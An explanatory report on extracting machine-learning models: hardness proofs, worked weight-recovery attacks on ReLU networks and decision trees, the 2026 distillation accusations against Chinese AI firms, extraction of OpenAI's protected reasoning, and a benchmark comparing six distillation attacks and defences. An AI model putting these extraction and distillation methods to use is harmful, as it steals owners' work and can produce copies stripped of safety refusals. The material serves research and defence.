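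If k features can each take p different values, there are p^k combinations, and for each one there is a network that responds only to that combination. A query that returns zero rules out just one of these networks, so in the worst case the attacker needs about p^k queries. A pixel in an ordinary image has 256 possible values, so with k = 4, extracting a network with only 12 units in its first layer could take about 4.3 billion queries. At the $0.50 per thousand queries that Google charged in 2016, that would cost over $2 million.

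However, the same network is easy to copy if the attacker only wants fidelity. A model that always returns zero agrees with it on all but one of the 4.3 billion combinations. Copying the network is hard only if the copy must match it on every x, as functional equivalence requires, or if D_F favours the hidden combination.

Checking for equivalence is also hard, even for someone who has the weights of both networks. Jagielski and colleagues show that it is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Their proof uses one of these problems, subset sum: given a list of numbers v and a total T, do any of the numbers add up to T? Let each input x be a string of zeros and ones that marks which numbers to include, so that x·v is their sum. For whole numbers, the network is

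f(x) = ReLU(x·v − T + ½) + ReLU(x·v − T − ½) − 2·ReLU(x·v − T).

The same bump returns ½ if the chosen numbers add up to T and zero if they don't. For the list 3, 5, 9 and 14 with T = 17, the network returns ½ for the input that selects 3 and 14 and the input that selects 3, 5 and 9. If T is 18, no selection works, so the network is equivalent to one that always returns zero. With four numbers there are only 16 inputs to try, but with 100 there are about 10³⁰.

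This matters to attackers as well as to people checking their work. If an attack could efficiently extract a functionally equivalent copy of any network, running it on f would solve the subset sum problem. If one of its queries gets a non-zero output, that query is a solution. If every output is zero, the attack cannot distinguish f from a network that always returns zero. Since the attack works on any network, f must be such a network, and there is no solution.

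The proof depends on restricting inputs to zeros and ones. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) allow any real numbers as inputs and show that an algorithm can then quickly test whether networks with one hidden layer are equivalent. For two or more hidden layers, the problem is coNP-complete. It is easy to check that two networks differ on a given input, but nobody knows a fast way to rule out that such an input exists. Gegenfurtner and colleagues have a fast test for a special class of networks with two hidden layers, provided the weights are free of unlikely coincidences.

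Asking for a looser match on every input doesn't make the checking easier. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that showing two networks' outputs stay within a tolerance ε of each other is still coNP-complete. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) shows that finding an input on which two networks' most probable labels differ is NP-complete. Estimating fidelity on a distribution is simpler. If two models agree on 10,000 inputs drawn at random from D_F, one can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs from that distribution.

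The remaining limit concerns attackers who train a substitute. *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (Das, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2019) considers learners that get only averages over many examples, such as how often a certain feature goes with a certain answer, each with a small error. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, counts as such a learner.

Das and colleagues give these learners a network with random weights whose units each output +1 or −1. Each layer tends to push the representations of two different inputs closer to a right angle. After enough layers, the network's output on one input reveals almost nothing about its output on another, and its correlation with any fixed function shrinks exponentially with the depth h. To beat guessing by a fixed margin, a learner therefore needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with h.

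They also tested this in practice by generating 10 million examples from random networks with 2 to 20 layers and training students with the right structure on them. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the students scored close to 1 for shallow networks and about 0.5 for deep ones. This happened with ReLU and sigmoid units too, though sigmoid networks remained learnable at greater depths, with scores still around 0.95 at 11 layers before a sudden drop.

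Jagielski and colleagues state the result for random networks in general, and conclude that most attacks by substitute training will have the same problem. That goes a little beyond the proof, which covers only the +1/−1 units. For ReLU units, Das and colleagues leave the crucial step as a conjecture. *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020) points out this restriction and gives an exponential bound for its own class of random networks.

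A real attacker also gets more than averages, because each query returns an exact answer to an input the attacker chose. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) shows that, if either of two standard cryptographic assumptions holds, no efficient learner can closely approximate every ReLU network of a certain fixed depth, even if it can query any input. This is a stronger obstacle than the network with the hidden combination, because the error is averaged over typical inputs, so an attacker can't avoid it by accepting errors on rare ones. However, an efficient method of learning from queries does exist for networks with one hidden layer.

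### What the worst cases mean for trained networks

These results rule out an efficient attack that works on every network, but they don't show that any particular network is hard to copy. Image classifiers aren't trained to respond to a single combination of four pixels, and a trained network's weights are no longer random.

Trained networks are also probably easier to extract because, as Jagielski and Papernot point out, the owner got the model by running a learning algorithm, so an attacker should be able to learn a reasonable one too. Gradient descent is unlikely to have produced a target that no gradient-based learner could approximate. This argument applies better to an attacker who wants an accurate model than to one who wants to match the target's predictions, because two runs of the same algorithm can reach the same accuracy with different mistakes. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments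 with substitute training, this randomness kept fidelity below 100% even on trained targets.

The worst cases show that any efficient attack claiming functional equivalence must make assumptions about the target. The weight-recovery attack by Jagielski and colleagues, for instance, assumes a single hidden layer narrower than the input. Attacks do work under such assumptions. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) reports functionally equivalent extraction from labels alone, on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits or small photographs, although the computation required limits the method to networks with few neurons.

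Some of the difficulty may return in deeper networks. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, look at neurons that are on for almost every input. To recover such a neuron's weights directly, an attacker who sees only labels has to find an input that switches it off, which gets exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. Ignoring the neuron leaves an error too big to neglect. This problem is a less contrived relative of the hidden combination, and it led them to dispute an earlier finding that the effort of label-only extraction always grows polynomially. They propose getting around it by recovering the missing values from deeper layers.

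Jagielski and Papernot say that limited access may prevent fidelity extraction of some models, but that it may be impossible to prevent either fidelity or accuracy extraction of others if the attacker can make enough queries and gets accurate answers. In such cases, the owner may have to rely on watermarks instead.

### What the scheme leaves out

Oliynyk and colleagues object that the scheme covers only behaviour stealing, and only for neural networks. The second objection is only partly fair. Jagielski and colleagues do assume that both the target and the copy are neural networks, but their table includes attacks on linear models and decision trees, and the three lower definitions apply to any function that returns class probabilities.

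The complaint about behaviour is more serious, because the scheme cannot classify an attack that makes no copy, such as Wang and Gong's attack to recover the regularisation strength. In their systematic survey, Zhao and colleagues list architecture, hyperparameters and even samples of the training data among attackers' targets, and none of the four formulas could measure the success of an attempt to get them.

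Jagielski and colleagues call these attacks "orthogonal to, but compatible with" their own work, because information about a model makes extraction easier. They treat the architecture and training procedure as things an attacker may already know, just as the attacker may already have suitable data. On this view, stealing a hyperparameter makes the attacker better informed, and the scheme then applies to whatever the attacker does next.

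For architecture, this is hard to reconcile with their own definitions. They say that a model consists of its architecture and its parameters, and exact extraction requires both to be identical, so an attacker who recovers the architecture has achieved part of the strictest goal. Their reasoning fits training hyperparameters better. Two owners could use different batch sizes and end up with the same function, in which case even a functionally equivalent copy would not reveal which batch size the target's owner chose.

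## Sorting attacks by the capability passed on: distillation of language models

The best-known extraction cases of 2026 concern language models and fit neither scheme neatly. The AI companies and government officials who reported them care mainly about the capability a competitor gains, such as skill at writing software. They don't accuse anyone of taking weights, as Carlini and colleagues took the last layer of two OpenAI models, or of wanting a copy that answers every question as the target would.

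Even those who object to unauthorised distillation accept that the technique itself is ordinary. Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), notes that AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), also call the technique widely adopted, but object to unauthorised use because it takes unfair advantage of the effort and money that went into the original model. The companies call such use adversarial distillation. OpenAI, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, applies the term to any systematic effort to train, copy or "improve" a model using another model's output without its owner's permission. The word "improve" makes this definition very broad. It covers a company that uses the target's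 answers to make its existing model better at coding, even if the two models have nothing else in common.

Officials and companies give different reasons for worrying about capability. In its issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that attackers can replicate a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. The think tank CNAS (2026) is more concerned with competition between countries. It argues that Chinese developers lock in gains with every generation of American models they distil, just as AI may be about to speed up AI research.

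### The accusations

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, or roughly 670 per account.

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts were after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading of answers; rewording of politically sensitive replies |
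| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; operating a computer; vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding; use and coordination of tools |

Anthropic traced the accounts to the companies using network addresses, request metadata and other signs, and said it was highly confident in the result. It detected MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This switch would make sense for an attacker that wanted a better teacher to make its own model more capable, but not for one that wanted a faithful copy of the old model.

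In a joint advisory on distillation published on 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a broader accusation, naming Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had named. They said that the companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

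In the advisory, the agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, so either the dates or the list must be wrong.

On 30 September, OpenAI made its own accusation, about the extraction of protected reasoning, the model's working-out that OpenAI withholds from customers. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI noticed a low level of activity on 1 July, then saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign, there were 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, and that it was unclear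 whether the rest was related. Johnson points out that OpenAI published no technical evidence for this. It told his publication that it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

### The replies

The Chinese government has rejected the American government's accusations. A commerce ministry spokesperson called them groundless and accused the United States of double standards, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, in some cases on Chinese models. The foreign ministry called the agencies' claims unfounded accusations and smears, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

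When the Trump administration accused Moonshot in July of building its flagship model with Anthropic's technology, China offered a different defence, insisting that its AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Researchers outside the government also supported Moonshot. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that they objected that there was no evidence for the distillation claims, and that some highlighted Kimi K3's technical innovations. Johnson asked Moonshot about OpenAI's accusation in September but reported no reply.

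The defence that distillation is common practice doesn't depend much on whether Moonshot did it, but the defence that Chinese progress is independent depends heavily on that, and somebody could in principle check. The commerce ministry's argument is sound within its limits, since the accusers themselves accept that distillation is legitimate. But the ministry's reported statement doesn't address their complaint that the companies broke the terms of service and used fraudulent accounts.

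### What the accusers measured

All the figures above describe traffic: accounts, prompts, exchanges and tokens. None of them describes the resulting models. Anthropic writes that Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, and the agencies write that distillation shortens development and saves money. Both claims may well be true, but counting exchanges can't establish them. To measure the capability passed on, one would have to compute

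gain = A(with the target's outputs) − A(without them),

where A is the score on some test of the same model, trained in the same way apart from those outputs. Only the company that trained the model can easily run the second half of the comparison.

OpenAI ran a comparison of this kind on its own student models and reported it on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's mass account bans, OpenAI started two students from the same base model. One learned from a teacher's exact reasoning and the other from the summaries and final answers that ordinary users see. The student trained on exact reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity benchmarks. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, adds that the training combined supervised fine-tuning, in which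 a model learns to imitate examples, with a little reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores given to its attempts.

This is good evidence that exact reasoning passes on more capability than a summary does. Measuring the whole gain would take a third student trained on neither. Because OpenAI made both students, the result can't show how much Moonshot or anyone else gained.

OpenAI's other figure measures how often attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded, not what a student model might have learned from that reasoning. In OpenAI's internal tests, the success rate fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. O’Shei objects to the policy of hiding the reasoning, arguing that users pay for it and need to see it to notice when an autonomous process is going wrong.

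### Comparing free text

Someone with access to both the target and the copy could measure fidelity, which is how often their outputs match. This works well for a spam filter, which has only two possible answers, but poorly for a language model. Asked whether 17 is a prime number, one model might write "Yes, 17 is prime" and the other "Yes. Only 1 and 17 divide it." Both replies give the same answer, but an exact comparison would count them as a mismatch.

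A copy is less likely to match the target's whole reply when the reply is longer. If the copy picks the same token as the target 99% of the time, independently at each step, the chance that a 200-token reply matches from beginning to end is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Many services also choose tokens partly at random, so the target itself would often give two different replies to the same question.

Researchers therefore use other measures, such as **benchmark accuracy**, the share of correct answers on a fixed set of questions. For multiple-choice questions, the tester can check which option the model gives the highest probability, without having it write an answer. For mathematical problems, a program can extract the final number from the reply and check it.

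Another is a **text-similarity score**, which compares the copy's reply with the target's reply to the same prompt. BERTScore, a common one, uses a language model to turn each token into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. It then matches every token in one reply with the most similar token in the other and averages the similarities, in both directions. Even unrelated texts get a fairly high raw score, so researchers often rescale the results:

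rescaled score = (raw score − b) / (1 − b),

where b is the typical score of unrelated texts. If b were 0.80, a raw score of 0.90 would become 0.50. Identical texts score 1, unrelated ones score about 0, and some pairs come out below 0. The score tolerates different wording, which is its purpose, but it can also be too forgiving. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" share nearly all their words and mean opposite things.

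Researchers can also measure **human preference**. Judges see two replies to the same prompt, without knowing which model wrote which, and choose the better one. If they choose the copy's reply over the target's half the time, they consider the two models about equally good. This method captures qualities that a benchmark misses, such as clarity and tone, but it costs more and depends on the judges' tastes. It also doesn't measure imitation, since a copy could win half the comparisons while replying quite differently from the target every time.

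### Six attacks on the same model

A benchmark that Liu and colleagues published in October 2026 shows how much the choice of measure matters. They attacked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available language model with about 70 billion parameters, and built every substitute from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each of the six attacks had 1,000 queries. Four of them drew their queries from the same pool, mostly questions that real users had asked chatbots.

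The attacks differ in how they use the target's replies. SeqKD trains the substitute directly on them. Model Leeching extracts the answer from each reply and trains only on that. SODA pairs the target's reply with one of the substitute's own and trains the substitute to prefer the target's. LoRD also compares candidate replies, in repeated rounds. QEDKS trains on full replies but generates its own follow-up questions, and GAD uses a second model to judge the substitute's replies.

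Liu and colleagues measured capability as the average accuracy on six tests, including science questions, exam questions and school mathematics. They also compared the models' writing on 3,000 other prompts, using rescaled BERTScore. They call this fidelity, although it measures average similarity rather than the share of matching answers. Finally, they measured repetition, the proportion of four-token sequences in a reply that repeat an earlier one. For example, one of the five sequences in "the cat sat on the cat sat on" is a repeat, which gives 0.2.

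| Attack | Average accuracy | Similarity to the target's text | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 61.12% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| SeqKD | 61.10% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | 61.05% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| QEDKS | 59.10% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| LoRD | 57.41% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| GAD | 55.80% | 0.148 | 0.563 |

QEDKS ranks first on text similarity and fourth on accuracy. The top three attacks are too close in accuracy to rank, but one of them, Model Leeching, has by far the lowest similarity. This is probably because its substitute learned only from bare answers, so it can choose the right option in a test but doesn't write like the target. An attacker who wants a question-answering service might be satisfied with Model Leeching, but one who wants to pass the copy off as the original would do better with QEDKS.

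Average accuracy also hides differences between tasks. GAD is last overall and has the most repetitive output, yet it scores highest on school mathematics (86.05%) and on WinoGrande (68.27%), a test of working out what an ambiguous word refers to. On the exam questions it scores 35.10%, compared with 63.35% for Model Leeching. If the attacks are sorted by the mathematical ability they pass on, GAD is the strongest of the six.

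These numbers can't reveal how much capability the attacks passed on, because Liu and colleagues report no scores for the target or for the substitute before training. There is reason to suspect that it wasn't much. They repeated four of the attacks with 100 and 10,000 queries:

| Attack | Accuracy with 100 / 1,000 / 10,000 queries | Text similarity with 100 / 1,000 / 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
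| SODA | 60.86% / 61.12% / 61.44% | 0.344 / 0.338 / 0.159 |
| SeqKD | 60.70% / 61.10% / 60.54% | 0.343 / 0.337 / 0.139 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68% / 61.05% / 56.30% | 0.337 / 0.073 / −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.88% / 59.10% / 57.69% | 0.350 / 0.349 / 0.350 |

With a hundred times as many queries, accuracy rose by 0.6 points for SODA and fell for the other three attacks. Most of the substitutes' ability probably came from the starting model, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions. Anthropic's cases involved far more exchanges, aimed at particular skills, so the result may not carry over to them. Still, it is a reason not to infer capability from the number of queries.

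The extra queries also made some copies write less like the target. With 10,000 queries, SeqKD's repetition rose to 0.464, so nearly half of the four-token sequences in its replies were repeats. Its accuracy hardly changed, presumably because five of the six tests are multiple choice and don't require any writing.

Ranking attacks by capability and by similarity sometimes gives the same order. Liu and colleagues ran three of the attacks on a second pair of models, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the target and a substitute that had not yet learned to follow instructions. QEDKS came first on both measures (63.34% for capability and 0.142 for similarity), SODA second (57.68% and 0.043) and SeqKD third (57.62% and −0.019).

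They also used this second pair to test defences. The American agencies advise companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation. On the capability view, such a defence works if the student ends up less capable. Ma and colleagues' method, which rewrites each reply before the customer sees it, lowered the substitutes' accuracy by between 0.3 and 0.8 points. Another method, antidistillation sampling, lowered accuracy by 3.5 points for QEDKS but only 0.8 for SeqKD, and raised it by 0.6 for SODA.

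The benchmark also suggests that outsiders would struggle to settle the accusations by questioning a suspect model. DuFFin, a published test, compares the target's and the suspect's answers to the same multiple-choice questions and treats high agreement as a sign of copying. Liu and colleagues tried it on three substitutes that they had trained on the target's replies and four models that they had not trained this way. The substitutes agreed with the target on 25%, 25% and 47% of the 508 questions, and the other models agreed on 28% to 71%. The model with the highest agreement, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is a smaller relative of the target from the same developer, which probably explains its score.

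### Where distillation falls in the older schemes

Oliynyk and colleagues' 2023 survey would classify these campaigns as behaviour stealing by substitute training, and then under level of effectiveness if success is measured by a benchmark score. Jagielski and colleagues' scheme would classify them as task accuracy extraction, with theft as the motive.

Distilling a single capability from a language model fits the definition of task accuracy extraction, which doesn't require the attacker to want everything the target can do. The test inputs come from the distribution D_A, which can consist entirely of programming problems. The formula then measures only the capability that the attacker was after.

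The formula for accuracy extraction leaves out the target model, so a high score doesn't show that anything passed from one model to the other. Kimi K3's accuracy, for example, doesn't show whether Moonshot distilled Claude. The accusers care about how much a model gained from distillation, and how much time and money that saved. If one company reached a given accuracy after a year of research and another reached it after a month of queries, accuracy extraction would score them the same.

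Both schemes also depend on there being a single target. If the agencies are right, DeepSeek used models from four American companies. Its model cannot have fidelity to all of them where their outputs differ, and its fidelity to any one of them is irrelevant.

A target's refusal to help with a cyberattack is part of its behaviour, so a copy with perfect fidelity would also refuse. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum warn of copies that have the target's skills but not its refusals, which means they have low fidelity on those requests. Accuracy on a coding benchmark wouldn't show whether a copy had kept the refusals. Anthropic considers it unlikely that distilled models keep the safeguards, but it reports no test of this. Such a test would need to measure the copy's capability and its refusals separately.

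Finally, some of the alleged activity doesn't involve copying answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that the grades could serve as scores in reinforcement learning. The student then learns which of its own answers are good and may never see one of Claude's. Anthropic also says attackers use its model to generate tens of thousands of tasks for a student to practise on. Here the target supplies the questions, and the student's skill comes from working on them. Neither activity fits well under substitute training, in which the target labels the attacker's inputs.

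## Is recovering the parameters a different goal from copying the behaviour?

Companies accused of distillation allegedly copied what a model can do without learning any of its weights, while other attackers try to recover the weights. Oliynyk and colleagues make this the main division in their 2023 survey, whereas Jagielski and colleagues place both kinds of attack on one scale, according to how closely the copy matches the target. The choice between these classifications would matter little if success at one goal always meant success at the other, which is nearly true for the simplest models.

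### Solving equations

Suppose a logistic regression has two inputs, like the spam filter, but its hidden weights are 2 and −1 and its bias is 0. The attacker queries (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the service returns 0.5, 0.881 and 0.269. As before, one more query than the number of inputs is enough. Inverting σ turns the three answers into 0, 2 and −1, which are the bias and, since the bias is zero, the two weights. Tramèr and colleagues attacked several models this way. Every copy gave the target's label on every input they tried, and its probabilities differed from the target's by less than one part in a billion.

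The attack needs precise answers to recover the weights. If the service rounded its probabilities to one decimal place, it would return 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3, and the same arithmetic would give weights of about 2.20 and −0.85. These are wrong by 10% and 15%, yet the copy would mislabel only about 3% of inputs if they were equally likely to lie in any direction from (0, 0). If the service returned only labels, the attacker could find the ratio of the weights but not their size, because a model with weights 4 and −2 would give every input the same label as the service's model.

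The equations for models with more than two classes aren't linear, but a computer can still solve them numerically. Tramèr and colleagues copied a five-class regression with 530 unknown parameters using 530 queries, and the copy agreed with the target on all the test data and random inputs. A neural network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons and 2,225 unknown parameters was harder to copy. One query per unknown gave 98.68% agreement on test data and 97.23% on random inputs, and five queries per unknown gave 99.96% and 99.99%.

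For the neural network, "solving" meant taking a model with the same structure and adjusting its parameters by gradient descent until its probabilities matched the target's. Tramèr and colleagues warn that this can produce a model that doesn't exactly match the target. The method is hard to distinguish from substitute training. Oliynyk and colleagues nevertheless classify equation solving on small neural networks as parameter stealing, although the results for this network are agreement scores, not comparisons of the weights.

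They also tried the attack on Amazon's online service. Extracting a model that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and cost $0.07. For a model that predicted people's incomes, they first had to work out how Amazon prepared the inputs, since it sorted each numerical value into a bin. They varied one value at a time until the output changed, to find the edges of the bins. The whole attack on this model took 1,485 queries and cost $0.15.

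A decision tree has no weights to solve for, so Tramèr and colleagues recovered its paths instead. The tree sends each input through a series of questions to a leaf. BigML returned the leaf's label with a confidence score, and they used this pair to identify the leaf. Suppose an e-mail with 50 links gets "spam, 0.83". The attacker tries 0 links and 100 links, gets different results, and narrows down where the result changes, say at 40 and 60. Doing this for every feature gives all the conditions for reaching that leaf, and every new pair of label and score reveals another leaf to explore. A tree with 26 leaves took 1,722 queries.

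Another version of the attack leaves some features blank, which makes the tree stop partway and lets the attacker work down from the first question. It needed only 1,150 queries for the same tree, and it works better when leaves share a tag. On a tree with 193 leaves but only 28 different tags, the basic attack's copy matched the original on 92.45% of the test data, and the copy made with blanks matched it on 100%.

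### Recovering a network with one hidden layer

Gradient descent isn't the only way to get at a neural network's weights. Jagielski and colleagues compute them directly for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, provided that the layer is narrower than the input and the attacker sees the logits as 64-bit numbers. A network with a single hidden neuron is enough to follow the steps:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − 4x₂ − 1) + 5.

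On one side of the line 2x₁ − 4x₂ = 1 the neuron is off and the output is always 5, while on the other side the output rises steadily. This change in slope along the line reveals the neuron, so the attacker begins by finding a point on the line, called a **critical point**.

To do this, the attacker moves along a line through the input space, here x₂ = 0. Near x₁ = 0 the output is constant at 5. At x₁ = 2 it is 14 and rises by 6 for each unit of x₁. If there is only one crease in between, it must lie where these two linear pieces meet, at x₁ = 0.5, and the output there must be 5. A query at that point confirms this. Any other output would mean that there was more than one crease, and the attacker would search a shorter stretch of the line. In a larger network, a long enough line crosses every neuron's crease once.

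The attacker next finds the **ratios** of the weights by measuring how much the slope changes across the crease at the critical point (0.5, 0) in each input direction. The slope changes by 6 along x₁, from 0 to 6, and by 12 along x₂, from −12 to 0. Each change is the size of an incoming weight times the outgoing weight, 2 × 3 and 4 × 3. Any other neurons would contribute equally on both sides and cancel out. Dividing 12 by 6 removes the outgoing weight and shows that the second incoming weight is twice the size of the first.

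These changes are positive whatever the signs of the weights, so the attacker also measures the change when both inputs increase together. It would be 12 + 6 = 18 if the two weights had the same sign, but it is 12 − 6 = 6, so they have opposite signs. The incoming weights are therefore in the ratio 1 to −2. With weights of 1 and −2, the bias must be −0.5, because the neuron's input is zero at (0.5, 0).

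The attacker still doesn't know which side of the crease switches the neuron on, because the weights (1, −2) with bias −0.5 and the weights (−1, 2) with bias 0.5 describe the same crease. To find out, the attacker steps away from the crease in a direction that changes only this neuron's input. Such a direction exists because the layer has fewer neurons than the input has dimensions. At (1.5, 0) the output is 11, and at (−0.5, 0) it is still 5. The neuron is therefore on at (1.5, 0), so the first weights and bias are right.

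The **last layer** is then simple, because the attacker can compute the hidden neuron's output for any input. It is 0 at (0.5, 0), where the network returns 5, and 1 at (1.5, 0), where the network returns 11. The outgoing weight is 6, the final bias is 5, and the recovered network is

f̂(x₁, x₂) = 6·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5) + 5.

Jagielski and colleagues ran the attack on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, and compared the labels on 10,000 test images:

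| Size of the network (parameters) | Approximate number of queries | Fidelity of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 150,000 | 100% |
| 25,000 | 300,000 | 100% |
| 50,000 | 600,000 | 100% |
| 100,000 | 1.2 million | 99.98% |

The largest copy disagreed with its target on two images. Jagielski and colleagues traced such errors to the slope measurements, about one in 10,000 of which goes wrong. A wrong weight would do little harm by itself, but the attacker uses it to compute the neuron's bias, and a wrong bias affects every input. Repairing these errors by training raised fidelity to 100% at 100,000 parameters and gave 99.31% at 400,000. The best copies therefore came from combining computed weights with training on the target's answers.

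### Why the outputs don't fix the weights

The recovered network doesn't have the owner's weights. The owner has 2, −4 and −1 going into the neuron and 3 coming out, while the attacker has 1, −2, −0.5 and 6. With x₂ set to zero and the final bias left out, the two networks are

3·ReLU(2x − 1) = 6·ReLU(x − 0.5).

At x = 2 both sides equal 9, and below x = 0.5 both are zero. They are equal everywhere because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, so the factor c can move between a neuron's incoming weight and bias and its outgoing weight. The function 3,000·ReLU(0.002x − 0.001) also behaves identically, although its outgoing weight differs from the owner's by 2,997.

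Each hidden neuron brings one such free factor. A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output has nine parameters, but its outputs can determine at most seven independent quantities. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved that this maximum equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons for every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer.

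They also proved that every such architecture has a whole region of parameter settings that the function fixes completely, apart from rescaling and the order of the neurons. Other settings have more freedom. For example,

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) + 1.

Here no rescaling or reordering turns the left-hand network into the right-hand one. With one hidden layer, this happens only in special cases where a group of neurons adds up to a straight line, and mathematicians have classified all of them. Gegenfurtner and colleagues know of no general description for deeper networks. Grillo and Montúfar show that, even when removing any neuron would change a network's function, weights that differ by more than rescaling and reordering can still compute that function. An attack that reproduces such a network's function exactly could therefore return weights that are not the owner's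 in any useful sense.

An attacker who sees only labels faces still more ambiguity. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extraction meets Distillation* that multiplying all the logits by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged, as does adding the same quantity, which can vary with the input, to every class's logit. Fitting a last layer to labels therefore gives a working classifier but does not recover the owner's last layer.

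### Measures that allow for this

One remedy is to line up the two networks before comparing them. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, match each recovered neuron with its closest counterpart, rescale it, adjust the next layer to compensate, and then subtract the weights. This alignment failed on some networks whose outputs were practically identical to the target's, so they suspected symmetries beyond rescaling and reordering. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) also adjusts for rescaling and reordering before it compares networks.

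The other remedy is to leave the weights alone and compare outputs. The (ε, δ)-functional equivalence in *Navigating the Deep* is a relative version of a measure by Carlini and colleagues. Theirs uses the absolute gap between two models f and g on a set of inputs S, and requires that

Pr[|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ, with x drawn from S.

With δ = 0 the condition covers every input, and checking it exactly is infeasible in general, so Carlini and colleagues compute an upper bound on the error. For δ = 10⁻⁹, they run both networks on a billion random inputs and take the largest difference.

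On a network with 100,480 weights, the attack in "Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models" used about 3 million queries. Its largest output error on a billion inputs was about 0.00000001, and no weight was off by more than about 0.0000000014 after alignment. The paper also tests the attack by Jagielski and colleagues on the same network, and reports an output error of about 28 and a weight error of about 0.29. Even on a network with 25,120 weights, that attack's output error was about 9. Jagielski and colleagues had reported 99.98% fidelity for the larger size and 100% for the smaller.

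The two tests aren't directly comparable, because the networks had different numbers of outputs and Carlini and colleagues used random inputs, most of which don't look like digits. Even so, the gap is surprisingly large. A method can match the network's labels on all or nearly all of 10,000 test images and still make large errors on other inputs. Claiming that an attack recovered a network's parameters therefore requires a stricter test than fidelity on natural data.

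### Deeper networks and less informative answers

With a second hidden layer, the attacker no longer knows which layer a crease belongs to and can't set a deep neuron's inputs directly, and small errors in one layer grow in the next. Carlini and colleagues recover the layers in order, starting from the input. They run the first-layer method on every crease they find. Two creases of the same first-layer neuron give the same weights, while creases from deeper layers give results that don't match anything. Once they have the first layer, they can compute its output for any input and attack the second layer as though it were the first. They refine each layer before moving on, which cuts its relative error from about 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻³⁵.

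The bottleneck was finding the neurons' signs, because in general the earlier method has to try every combination of signs in a layer. For 16 neurons that is 65,536 combinations, but for 256 it is about 10⁷⁷. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) replaced this search with methods whose running time grows only polynomially. In one of them, the attacker nudges the input to change a neuron's value as much as possible, then uses a statistical test on the outputs to determine the neuron's sign. But the experiments took the sizes of the weights as given. *Navigating the Deep* notes that the existing method for finding those sizes failed beyond the third layer, and repairs it.

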